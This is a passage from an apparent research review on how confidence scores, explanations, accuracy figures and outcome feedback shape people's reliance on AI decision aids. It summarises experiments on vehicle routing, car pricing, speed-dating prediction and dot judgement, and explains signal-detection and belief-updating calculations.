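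The workload ratings fit the attention prediction better. People rated low-confidence missions as harder than high-confidence ones by 0.38 points with the full display and by 0.21 with the brief display, a statistically significant difference. This would be expected if low confidence made people study the reasoning, because the full display gave them more of it to read. However, the researchers did not record where people looked, and any extra study did not help people catch more mistakes.

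The experiment weakly supports redundancy. The full display increased acceptance of correct advice by 6 points without labels and by 4 with them, an interaction on the border of significance (p = 0.05). It raised trust by 0.29 points without labels and by 0.10 with them, though that difference could easily be chance. But two kinds of information can be redundant only if each is useful alone, and with the brief display the labels raised d′ by just 0.04. This left almost no benefit for the full display to duplicate, so the experiment hardly tests redundancy for sensitivity.

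A rough 95% interval for the interaction on d′, calculated from the reported tests, runs from about −0.4 to 0.2. At the lower end, the labels would have eliminated the benefit of the full display, and at the upper end they would have increased it by half. The result is evidence against a strong version of the attention prediction, in which labels double the value of the reasoning, but it is compatible with a smaller increase, no effect, or a decrease.

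*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that people substitute one kind of information for another. Its 208 participants decided whether to use an aid's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone saw the aid's certainty as a percentage and could open two source documents. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the aid's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups given explanations.

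People in that experiment used the aid's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was high and 47% when its certainty was low. The explanations did not change how often people used the verdict or how much certainty affected that use. Low confidence also reduced reliance in the vehicle task, whichever display people had. In this experiment, though, the response to confidence was unwarranted, because Warren and colleagues had balanced the claims so that the verdict was no more likely to be correct when certainty was high.

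### When confidence helps

Confidence information had looked more promising in an earlier study of pilots. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots an aid for detecting and handling in-flight icing. Pilots who saw continual updates of the aid's confidence were less likely to follow its wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability.

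Tatasciore and colleagues attribute the difference to how accurate low-confidence advice was in each study. The icing aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low. If a decision has two options, rejecting all low-confidence advice from such an aid is right 75% of the time. Pilots commonly reported doing this, so they missed the occasions when that advice was correct. In the vehicle task, the same strategy would have been right on only 40% of low-confidence missions. The pilots' success therefore shows that people can follow a simple rule when one suits the display, but it is weaker evidence that they can weigh moderate doubts about the aid against their own judgement.

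Doubting the aid also helps little when a person has no better answer. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people predict from census records whether someone earned over $50,000. When people could see the aid's confidence, they followed the aid more often when its confidence was above 80%, as a designer would want, but their final accuracy did not improve. People were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the aid. Cases that were hard for the aid were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the aid even where its confidence was lowest.

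Zhang and colleagues tested explanations in a separate experiment, using charts showing how much each fact about the person contributed to the prediction. The charts changed neither reliance nor accuracy, but only nine people saw them, and nobody saw a chart and a confidence score together.

Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, combined explanations with confidence in a similar task with 112 people. The first group saw only the aid's prediction. The second also saw its confidence, and the third saw both of these plus how well the aid did on each type of prediction. The fourth saw all of this plus explanations of the individual prediction and of the aid's predictions in general.

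Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further, though people who had them understood the aid far better. When asked which fact mattered most in a particular prediction, 64% of them answered correctly, compared with nobody in the other three groups. But they were no better at recognising wrong predictions. When the person and the aid were both confident, the group with explanations became less accurate after seeing the aid's help. Papantonis and Belle think overreliance or too much information may explain this.

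Because the layers were cumulative, no group had explanations without confidence. The experiment shows what explanations added for people who already had the other information, but not whether they would have added more or less without it.

Confidence scores can also be unhelpful when people most need them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues studied a tournament in which teams of experienced quiz players gave an answer, saw two AI systems' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. When the players and the systems disagreed, choosing an answer by its reported confidence was little better than guessing. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful, and teams that saw such explanations abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. Because all the teams saw scores and explanations together, we can't tell whether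 the poor scores made the explanations less effective.

### Pricing cars

Two kinds of process information can also work together. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a large language model, assessed each car three times: from the photographs, from specifications such as mileage and age, and from everything together. The third assessment was the advice. Some people saw only this advice, while others also saw the other two assessments. Half of each group also got a short written explanation with every assessment they saw.

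Each person judged 16 cars, and the aid was right on 12 of them. Three car experts supplied the correct answers, which participants never saw. The aid gave no confidence figure, but people could easily read agreement between the photograph and specification assessments as a sign of confidence.

In the table, the last two columns apply the formulas for d′ and c to the overall rates in each group.

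| What people saw with the advice | Correct decisions | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Separate assessments | 63.1% | 72.1% | 36.3% | 0.23 | −0.47 |
| Explanation | 63.9% | 71.8% | 40.0% | 0.32 | −0.42 |
| Separate assessments and explanations | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

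Mishra and colleagues call the share of correct decisions "appropriate reliance", and each addition increased it. The other columns show that people given more information accepted more of both the good and the bad advice, while their ability to tell the two apart barely changed. Since three quarters of the advice was good, accepting more of it made them right more often. Someone who accepted all of it would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the four groups.

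Only the group that had both separate assessments and explanations did detectably better than the group that had neither, but this does not show that the two reinforce each other. Separate assessments alone added 1.4 points and explanations alone added 2.1, so if the effects simply added up, having both would add about 3.5 points. The group with both gained 5.1. The extra 1.7 points (figures are rounded) are the interaction, which was far from statistically significant. The researchers estimated that they could reliably detect an interaction only if it was about 5.9 points or more.

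### When agreement means nothing

Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that agreement between the photograph and specification assessments did not predict whether the advice was right. They grouped cars by whether the assessments agreed and whether the price was reasonable. From each group, they picked three cars with correct advice for every one with incorrect advice. The aid was therefore right 75% of the time, whether the assessments agreed or conflicted.

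They held accuracy equal because conflict usually comes with worse advice. Otherwise, if people followed the aid less when its assessments conflicted, they might have been responding sensibly to worse advice or merely reacting to the sight of a conflict. With accuracy equal, any change in reliance must come from the display.

Almost all of the change occurred when the assessments agreed. In those cases, seeing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut rejection of incorrect advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments conflicted, seeing them changed neither rate by more than one percentage point. People took agreement as confirmation, but it was weak confirmation because both assessments came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

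Whether this extra reliance helps depends on how accurate the aid is. If a is the share of advice that is right when the assessments agree, and people's reactions stay the same, seeing the assessments changes the share of correct decisions by

0.092 × a − 0.125 × (1 − a)

The advice in the experiment was right 75% of the time, which makes this a gain of 3.8 points. The gain would be 7 points if the advice were right 90% of the time, and it would become a loss below about 58%.

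The design also limits what we can conclude about people's ability to use such displays. No one could have used agreement or conflict to find the aid's errors, because the researchers had removed any connection between them. In a system where conflict did predict errors, people might learn to treat it as a warning, and relying more on the aid when its assessments agreed would be partly justified. Participants in this experiment could not have learned to do either, because they never found out which advice was right.

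The explanations may also have been hard to use because none of them addressed why the photographs conflicted with specifications such as mileage. The photograph explanation covered only the car's visible condition, the specification explanation covered only its technical details, and the researchers barred the overall explanation from mentioning any conflict. Tatasciore's full display, by contrast, let people trace a wrong recommendation to a particular mistake, although it did not help them reject more wrong advice.

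### Messages from a braking car

People can perform better with more information but like it less. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) used a driving simulator in which the car could brake by itself. Just before it did, drivers heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), or both. Those who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason and drove better with it. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

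Unlike in the other experiments, the car acted on its own and drivers had to respond at once. *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a Stanford dissertation on messages of this kind, covers four experiments in a simulator and on public roads. It reports that too much information overwhelmed drivers, who could not process several messages in the time they had. People choosing vehicles, by contrast, had 25 seconds and usually took less than half of that.

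## Confidence combined with stated and observed accuracy

People who see an aid's confidence often also know how accurate it was in past tests (stated accuracy) or in their own use (observed accuracy). These figures can conflict, as when an aid that got nine of its last twenty answers wrong gives its next answer with 95% confidence.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, varied confidence, stated accuracy and observed accuracy in one experiment with 1,224 people. Higher confidence made people believe more strongly that the advice was correct, but had little or no effect on how often they followed it. Higher stated and observed accuracy raised both belief and reliance.

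### Three figures about one aid

The task used speed-dating records, as Ahn's did, but asked for a yes-or-no prediction of whether a person would want to see their date again. Each participant made 40 predictions. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the aid's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, and rated from 0 to 1 how likely the aid was to be right.

Confidence, stated accuracy and observed accuracy each had two levels, which made eight groups. The aid's confidence was always between 0.5 and 0.8 or always between 0.8 and 1. Its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, which participants read in the instructions and again beside every piece of advice. Its observed accuracy was 55% or 95%.

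Participants saw observed accuracy only in a single summary after the first 20 cases, which gave the aid's accuracy over those cases (11 or 19 right) and their own accuracy before seeing the advice. They did not learn whether the aid was right on any particular case, so they could not tell whether its mistakes had come with lower confidence. At most, they could notice that the aid's average confidence did not match its accuracy, for example if its confidence had never fallen below 80% but only 55% of its answers were right.

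The groups that Rechkemmer and Yin compared always saw identical answers from the aid. In the first half, the four groups with the 55% aid saw one set of answers, and the four with the 95% aid saw another. In the second half, all eight groups saw the same 20 answers, of which 16 were correct.

### Belief moved more than behaviour

The table shows the effect, in standard deviations, of raising each figure from its lower to its higher level, with 95% confidence intervals. Belief is the average rating from 0 to 1. Agreement and switching are the two measures of reliance described earlier, and trust is a rating from 1 to 10.

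| Figure raised | Belief | Agreement | Switching | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the summary** | | | | |
| Confidence, 55% aid | 0.72 (0.55 to 0.89) | 0.12 (−0.04 to 0.28) | 0.15 (−0.01 to 0.31) | 0.00 (−0.16 to 0.16) |
| Confidence, 95% aid | 0.47 (0.31 to 0.64) | 0.16 (−0.01 to 0.32) | 0.06 (−0.10 to 0.22) | 0.01 (−0.14 to 0.18) |
| Stated accuracy, 55% aid | 0.26 (0.09 to 0.42) | 0.17 (0.02 to 0.34) | 0.17 (0.01 to 0.34) | 0.37 (0.20 to 0.53) |
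| Stated accuracy, 95% aid | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.44) | 0.15 (−0.01 to 0.31) | 0.30 (0.14 to 0.47) | 0.21 (0.05 to 0.38) |
| **After the summary** | | | | |
| Confidence | 0.56 (0.44 to 0.67) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.15) | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.14) |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 (0.16 to 0.38) | 0.15 (0.04 to 0.26) | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.31) | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.21) |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 (0.33 to 0.57) | 0.35 (0.23 to 0.46) | 0.75 (0.63 to 0.88) | 0.77 (0.64 to 0.90) |

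Even the effect on belief was modest in absolute terms. With the 55% aid, high confidence raised the average belief rating by 7.2 percentage points, although the midpoints of the two confidence ranges are 25 points apart.

Confidence may have had some effect on behaviour before the summary. The two estimates for agreement come from different people and average about 0.14, with an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.26. The estimates for stated accuracy average nearly the same, at 0.16. In a separate analysis of variance, Rechkemmer and Yin found a borderline effect of confidence on agreement with the 95% aid (p = 0.049). The evidence is firmer after the summary, when the interval for agreement rules out any effect of confidence above 0.17. Observed accuracy had about twice that effect on agreement and a much larger one on switching.

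The trust ratings for the first half need some caution because people gave both ratings at the end of the experiment, when they had to recall how much they had trusted the aid before they knew its record.

Rechkemmer and Yin offer several explanations for why belief rose but reliance did not. People may regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They may also have used the confidence score as a starting point for their belief rating, since both expressed the chance that the answer was correct on a scale from 0 to 1. Or people may switch to the aid's answer only when their belief passes some threshold. If someone needs to be 60% sure of the aid before giving up their own answer, raising their belief from 65% to 72% does not affect their choice. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

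Confidence figures can change decisions when people have little other information. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues asked 150 people how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, given a forecast of the chance of rain. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher, so one version of the forecast compensated by raising high calibrated probabilities and lowering low ones. Participants' decisions followed this version more closely than the other four, but they reported no more trust in it. Participants had no weather information of their own and no stated accuracy to weigh against the forecast.

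### Where the figures reinforced each other

Confidence raised belief more when stated accuracy was high. The interaction was 0.32 standard deviations with the 55% aid (−0.01 to 0.64), 0.38 with the 95% aid (0.07 to 0.70) and 0.23 after the summary (0.003 to 0.46). With the 95% aid, high confidence raised belief by 0.47 standard deviations on average, and the interaction implies an effect of about 0.28 when stated accuracy was 60% and 0.66 when it was 90%.

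This is a sensible way to combine the two figures. An aid that is right 60% of the time overall cannot be right 80% to 100% of the time on every kind of case. If its confidence is always in that range, either the confidence or the stated accuracy must be misleading. But the reinforcement was limited to belief, and confidence and stated accuracy showed no interaction on agreement, switching or trust.

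Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, predicted a similar interaction, in which people would stay closer to an accurate aid's ratings when those ratings were confident, but an inaccurate aid's confidence would make no difference. Their 373 participants judged whether written accounts were true, on a scale from −50 (a lie) to 50 (truthful). An aid with an accuracy of 54% or 89% gave its own rating on the same scale, and a rating further from zero meant more confidence.

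Instead, people's ratings were further from the aid's when the aid was more confident, especially when it judged an account to be a lie. The researchers interpret this as people rejecting confident accusations, but the measure exaggerates the effect. Someone who ignored the aid and rated every account at 20 would be 25 points from a hesitant accusation at −5 and 65 points from a confident one at −45. Comparing the two aids avoids most of this problem. When the aids were very confident, the gap was larger for the 54% aid than for the more accurate one. At lower confidence, the aid's accuracy made no significant difference. This suggests people discount high confidence from an aid with a poor record, as Rechkemmer and Yin found for belief.

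Stated and observed accuracy reinforced each other's effects on switching as well as on trust. Their interaction was 0.41 for switching (0.18 to 0.64) and 0.43 for trust (0.19 to 0.65). Stated accuracy had an effect of about 0.4 on switching among people who had seen the 95% record, but almost no effect among those who had seen the 55% record.

This agrees with earlier experiments in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), which used the same task without confidence scores. In one experiment, 757 people read that the aid's accuracy was either 60% or 90%. Those who read 90% switched more at first. They still switched more after a summary showed that the aid had been right every time, but not after a summary showed 55% accuracy. Another experiment, with 1,042 people, used a wider gap between the stated figures (50%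 and 90%), and the higher figure increased switching even after a 55% record. A poor record weakens the effect of stated accuracy but may not remove it.

### How much twenty cases can show

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may have given too much weight to a record of only 20 cases. Such a record is certainly imprecise. If an aid's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score over n cases is

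√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If an aid is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its observed accuracy over 20 trials is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. The 95% Wilson interval for the aid's true accuracy is 34% to 74% if it gets 11 of 20 right, and 76% to 99% if it gets 19 right.

These ranges are wide, but they do not overlap. People had good grounds for treating the two records differently.

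Whether the observed record should have outweighed the stated accuracy depends on whether the test cases resembled the new ones. In Yin's first experiment, the stated figures came from tests on 500 people. If a 90% figure rests on 500 similar cases, adding a record of 11 out of 20 lowers it only to 89%, or (450 + 11)/520, so the record should hardly matter. However, an aid that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer right in only about one in 17,000 sets of 20 cases, and an aid that is right 60% of the time would get 19 or more right in about one in 1,900. Such large mismatches gave people reason to suspect that the stated accuracy did not apply to the cases in front of them.

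The 55% record was still misleading, because the researchers had chosen the first 20 cases to produce it. In the second half, the aid was right 80% of the time in every group, while people were right 62.8% of the time before they saw its advice. Most people would have done better by always following the aid, so those who followed it less because of the record probably lost accuracy. The four measures do not show how much they lost, because none of them separates correct advice from incorrect advice.

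People may also have judged the aid's record against their own. In Yin's first experiment, with 1,994 people, the summary always gave the aid's accuracy as 80%. Agreement with the aid then rose in every group, even those that had read a stated accuracy of 90% or 95%. Yin and colleagues think this comparison explains the rise, since only 3.4% of people had matched or beaten the aid. But everyone saw the summary, so practice could explain some of the rise.

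### Changing a figure and adding one

Everyone in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment saw a confidence score, a stated accuracy and the summary. The experiment therefore compares the effects of high and low figures. It does not measure the effect of adding a figure that was not shown before, which can be very different.

Suppose people switch to the aid's answer in 40% of disagreements when they see no confidence score, 35% when they see a low score and 45% when they see a high one. Raising the score from low to high then increases switching by 10 percentage points, although showing scores makes no difference on average. If people instead switched in 50% of disagreements whether the score was high or low, showing scores would increase switching by 10 points and raising the score would have no effect.

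Yin's first experiment did include people who initially had no accuracy figure. Before the summary, people followed the aid more often if they had read an accuracy of 90% or 95% than if they had read none, but reading 60% or 70% made no detectable difference.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of showing an aid's confidence alongside its advice. Participants judged from census records whether someone earned more than $80,000, with help from an aid that was right in 80% of the 40 cases. The four groups had about 55 people each. One group saw only the aid's advice. The others also saw its stated accuracy, its confidence, or both its stated accuracy and its accuracy for similar people. The researchers chose the aid's eight mistakes so that half came with high confidence. After each case, all participants learned whether their decision was correct.

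The last three columns give the odds of following the advice, relative to the group that saw only the advice. Odds are the chance of following divided by the chance of not following.

| Added to the advice | Correct decisions | Correct advice | Errors with low confidence | Errors with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stated accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
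| Confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy for similar people, and stated accuracy | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Stated accuracy made people somewhat more willing to follow the aid generally, though its effects on the two kinds of error could have been due to chance. Confidence information made them more selective. They followed more of the correct advice and fewer of the low-confidence errors, but also more of the high-confidence errors. The 3.5-point gain in accuracy over advice alone was borderline statistically significant.

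Confidence had a clear effect on behaviour here because it varied from case to case. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, each person saw scores from a single range, and the analysis compared the averages of whole groups, so it could not show whether people followed the aid more at a confidence of 0.78 than at 0.52. Most participants also had little to gain from responding to such differences, because confidence was clearly related to correctness in only one of the four models that supplied the advice.

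In the income task described earlier, responding to the aid's confidence did not make people more accurate. According to Zhang and colleagues, one reason is that people already agreed with the aid on most high-confidence cases, so they had few answers to change.

Behzad's experiment does not show the combined effect of confidence and stated accuracy, because no group saw both the aid's confidence score and its stated accuracy. The last group saw a similar combination, but no group saw the accuracy for similar people on its own, so an interaction cannot be calculated.

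### Accuracy in a form people can use

The same record can yield several different percentages. In *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), 60 students kept a drifting circle on target while an aid searched drone photographs for threats. The aid raised an alarm if it detected a threat and otherwise stayed silent. Participants could check the photographs themselves, but they lost sight of the circle while they did.

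Over 50 trials, the less reliable of two aids gave 13 correct alarms and 11 false alarms, missed 2 threats, and correctly stayed silent 24 times. One group saw the aid's overall accuracy, (13 + 24)/50. Another saw how often its alarms were correct (13/24) and how often its silences were correct (24/26). A third saw how often the aid detected a threat when there was one (13/15) and stayed silent when there was none (24/35).

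| What people saw | Figures shown | Silences accepted unchecked | Alarms accepted unchecked | Points per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 47% | 32% | 10.6 |
| How often each signal was right | Alarm 54%, silence 92% | 84% | 18% | 11.0 |
| Detection rates | Threat 87%, no threat 69% | 38% | 33% | 9.9 |

Across both aids, the detection rates led to lower scores than either of the other forms. Detection rates are easy to misread. Someone who took 87% as the chance that an alarm was right, and 69% as the chance that a silence was, would think alarms more dependable than silences, when the opposite was true. Working out the correct figures requires knowing how common threats are, which participants had to estimate.

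Du and colleagues compared confidence with stated accuracy as alternatives. The confidence information in effect had two levels, one for how often alarms were right and one for how often silences were right, while the stated accuracy covered both. People who knew how often each signal was right accepted far more silences without checking. They relied on silences more appropriately, but their scores were not detectably higher. The differences in accepting alarms and in trust could be due to chance.

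### Confidence and the kind of error

Two aids can have the same accuracy and confidence but make different kinds of mistake. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, asked 130 people to supervise an aid that sorted pictures into cats and dogs. In each of five rounds, people had 18 seconds to check 15 pictures. The aid misclassified five and marked all five with a yellow border, indicating confidence below 80%. For half the participants, the misclassified pictures showed cats and dogs. For the rest, they showed other small animals, such as squirrels, which the aid had not been trained to classify.

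People who saw the unfamiliar animals rated their understanding of how the aid worked at 3.18 out of 5, compared with 2.85 among those who saw it confuse cats with dogs. In many of their comments, they explained the errors by saying that the aid knew only cats and dogs. The other group had to guess, and suggested poor lighting or unusual breeds. The two groups did not differ detectably in how well they thought the aid performed or in how willing they were to rely on it.

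The better understanding did not help people correct the aid's mistakes. Those who saw unfamiliar animals fixed 4.25 of the five mistakes per round, compared with 4.57 in the other group, and spent about half a second less on each correction. Harris and colleagues suggest the group that saw unfamiliar animals may have become complacent. However, the two groups saw different pictures, and one had to choose "other" while the second swapped "cat" and "dog", so the small gap may have nothing to do with trust.

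Some participants checked every picture despite the borders. One noticed that the aid was wrong only when its confidence was low, but still did not trust it enough to skip checking the other pictures.

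## Confidence combined with a verdict after every case: learning what confidence means

A confidence figure helps only if a person knows how often the aid is right when it shows that figure. People who get a verdict after every case can work this out, even if the aid is badly calibrated. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), people learned over 50 trials to interpret an aid that overstated its confidence about as well as one that understated it. But when high confidence was a sign that the aid was wrong, 44% of people never learned to use the confidence figure.

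### Four aids that differed only in their confidence

On each trial, the 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the aid's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer, to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the aid was right or wrong, earned a cent if they judged correctly, and found out immediately whether they had. This verdict also showed whether the aid was right, since there were only two possible judgements. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the aid's confidence was the only clue to whether it was right.

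The aid was right half the time for everyone. The four groups differed in which confidence figures accompanied its right and wrong answers.

| Condition | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
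| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

The confidence figures for right and wrong answers overlapped so little that someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of trials correctly. Even the "standard" aid was not calibrated in the sense used earlier. When it displayed 60% confidence, it was right about 96% of the time, and when it displayed 40%, it was right about 4% of the time. People in this group therefore had to learn that small differences in confidence meant large differences in accuracy.

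Extra information made people better at telling good advice from bad in this experiment, whereas in most of those described so far it mainly made them more or less willing to accept advice. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, the standard group's acceptance of correct answers rose from 72% to 90%, and its acceptance of wrong ones fell from 48% to 18%. Calculated with the formulas given earlier, the group's d′ rose from 0.63 to 2.20, with little change in bias. The reversed group's d′ rose from about −0.44 to about 1.00. It was negative at first because people accepted more wrong answers than right ones.

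Li and Steyvers counted people as learners if they judged more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. By this standard, 44% of the reversed group failed to learn, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. The cut-off is rough, since someone guessing would pass it about 13% of the time. Still, the reversed group's average of 69% seems to combine two very different levels of performance. If the non-learners were right half the time, the learners must have averaged about 84%, nearly as good as the other three groups.

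### A model of how belief changes

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how people translate the aid's confidence, c, into their own belief that it is right, v. The model uses log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the aid is right. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 90% has log odds of 2.20, and 10% has −2.20. The translation is

log odds of v = b + w × log odds of c

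The number b is general trust, or how far the person believes the aid when its confidence is 50%. The number w is the weight they give to the aid's confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 believes the aid exactly as much as its stated confidence. If w is 0, they ignore confidence, and if w is negative, they believe the aid less when its confidence is higher.

After each verdict, the person compares the outcome, g, with what they expected. The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The two numbers then change by

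new b = b + α₁ × (g − v)

new w = w + α₂ × (g − v) × log odds of c

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to describe conditioning. A more surprising outcome causes a larger change, and the learning rates α₁ and α₂ scale the change.

On average, participants began with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. Suppose the aid gives an answer with 90% confidence. The log odds of the person's belief are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20, or about 2.12, which is a belief of 89%. The answer then proves wrong, so the prediction error is 0 − 0.89. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.18 for both numbers,

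new b = 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.89 = 0.44

new w = 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.34

| Aid's confidence | Belief before the error | Belief after the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 43% |
| 50% | 65% | 61% |
| 90% | 89% | 76.5% |

General trust (b) falls because the aid did worse than expected. The weight on confidence (w) falls because the aid was highly confident when it made the mistake, so its confidence looks like a poorer guide. The person now believes the aid more than before when its confidence is only 10%, because low confidence counts less against it. A mistake at 50% confidence would have lowered b and left w unchanged, since the log odds of 50% are zero. A mistake at 10% confidence would have raised w, because the low confidence would have been a useful warning.

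One confident mistake also outweighs one confident success. With the same learning rates, the aid would need six correct answers in a row at 90% confidence to restore the person's belief at that level.

### What people learned and failed to learn

w rose from 0.45–0.65 to 2.7–2.9 in the standard, overconfident and underconfident groups. General trust fell to −1.9 with the overconfident aid and rose to 2.5 with the underconfident one. By these averages, people came to think the overconfident aid was more likely right than wrong once its confidence passed about 66%. The best cut-off was about 75%, so they had corrected for most of the overconfidence. They would still have tended to accept answers given at 70% confidence, though only about a quarter of those were right.

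The non-learners in the reversed group finished with a w of 0.01, compared with −2.15 for the learners. Both had started with positive values, so the non-learners had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not begun to treat it as a bad one.

The researchers estimated separate learning rates for right and wrong answers. With the overconfident aid, general trust changed faster after wrong answers (0.46, versus 0.29 after right ones), while the weight on confidence changed mainly after right answers (0.55, versus 0.05 after wrong ones). If the person in the example had these rates, the confident mistake would lower b to 0.19 but w only to 0.59. The person would trust the aid less but still pay attention to its confidence, which is the appropriate response to overconfidence.

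Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that reveal most about the aid. But participants could not have known at the start which aid they had, and the model keeps each person's rates fixed throughout. The differences in rates may therefore summarise what each group ended up learning without explaining how people knew which outcomes to learn from.

The model matched 75% of individual judgements. It assumes that beliefs shift after every verdict, but *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that 67.3% of the beliefs people reported about an AI did not change after a verdict.

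### Recovering from a run of confident mistakes

People may take longer to recover from confident mistakes than the example suggests. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people judge an aid's answers to 60 invented questions. Participants saw the aid's confidence, judged whether its answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then got the verdict. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong and had confidence of at least 70%. Confidence was a good guide again for the last 45 answers, but this group still bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such run. Bets fell less after five correct answers with low confidence.

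A further experiment varied the number of confident mistakes. From trial 41 onwards, people who had seen five could again tell which answers to accept, judging 90% correctly compared with 92% among people who had seen none. But they bet less on their judgements, an average of 5.3 cents compared with 6.8. A low bet does not necessarily mean that they thought the aid was wrong, because they were betting on their own judgement of it. Losing money may also have made them more cautious.

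### How much of the learning depends on verdicts

Everyone in Li and Steyvers's experiment received both confidence and verdicts, so it did not measure the effect of either alone. The design implies that verdicts without confidence would have been useless, because nothing else distinguished the aid's right answers from its wrong ones. With confidence but no verdicts, people could only have relied on their initial beliefs, which gave at most about 62% accuracy in the standard group's first ten trials.

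Accuracy would then be about 50% with neither kind of feedback, 50% with verdicts alone, 62% with confidence alone and 86% with both, an interaction of 24 points. In Mishra's car-pricing task, the interaction was 1.7 points. But the dot task practically guaranteed a large interaction, because it gave people no other way to judge the aid.

Mistakes were also unusually common, at about 25 in 50 cases. With a more accurate aid, people would have fewer mistakes to learn from, as in the speed-dating task.

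People who can judge a case for themselves may need verdicts less. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, asked 46 people which of two boxes held more dots. The numbers did differ, so participants could judge for themselves. They answered, heard one of four simulated advisers, and answered again. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one adviser was always right when she said she was sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to her accuracy. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

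Participants trusted the advisers with informative confidence more and were more influenced by their advice. Verdicts made no detectable difference to either effect, but with 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Among people who got no verdicts, the effect on trust was borderline significant (p = 0.05).

Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people without verdicts use their own answers as a substitute. If a person is right with probability p, an adviser with probability q, and their errors are independent, they will agree on a two-option question with probability

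p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

A person who is right 71% of the time will agree with the better advisers in 63% of cases and with the worse ones in 54%. The advisers' accuracy differs by 20 points, but their agreement with the person differs by only about 8, so agreement is a weak signal of accuracy. The signal improves if people give more weight to agreement when they are sure of their own answer. If the person and the adviser tend to make the same mistakes, agreement becomes misleading because they will agree when both are wrong.

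Verdicts can also limit the aid's influence on people's confidence in themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), 270 people predicted incomes alone, then with an aid, then alone again. Half got a verdict after every answer. The aid's confidence averaged 80%, matching its accuracy, while people working alone were right 64% of the time. On average, people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the aid's. After the aid was removed, people's confidence was still closer to the aid's than at the start if they had received no verdicts, but no longer differed significantly from its starting level if they had. For about three quarters of participants, moving closer to 80% made their calibration worse, because they were already overconfident.

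### When the verdict comes late

Outside experiments, a verdict often arrives only after a series of decisions. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one aid recommended how many aircraft to send to defend and another recommended how many to send to attack. Players chose the numbers and saw a final score when the game ended. Of the 26 people analysed, 13 also saw a confidence score with each recommendation.

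Scores depended most on the timing of the defence, and players did best when they sent out defensive aircraft late and gradually. After a bad game, however, players who kept the same defence often switched from attacking early to attacking late, although the timing of the attack mattered less. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions.

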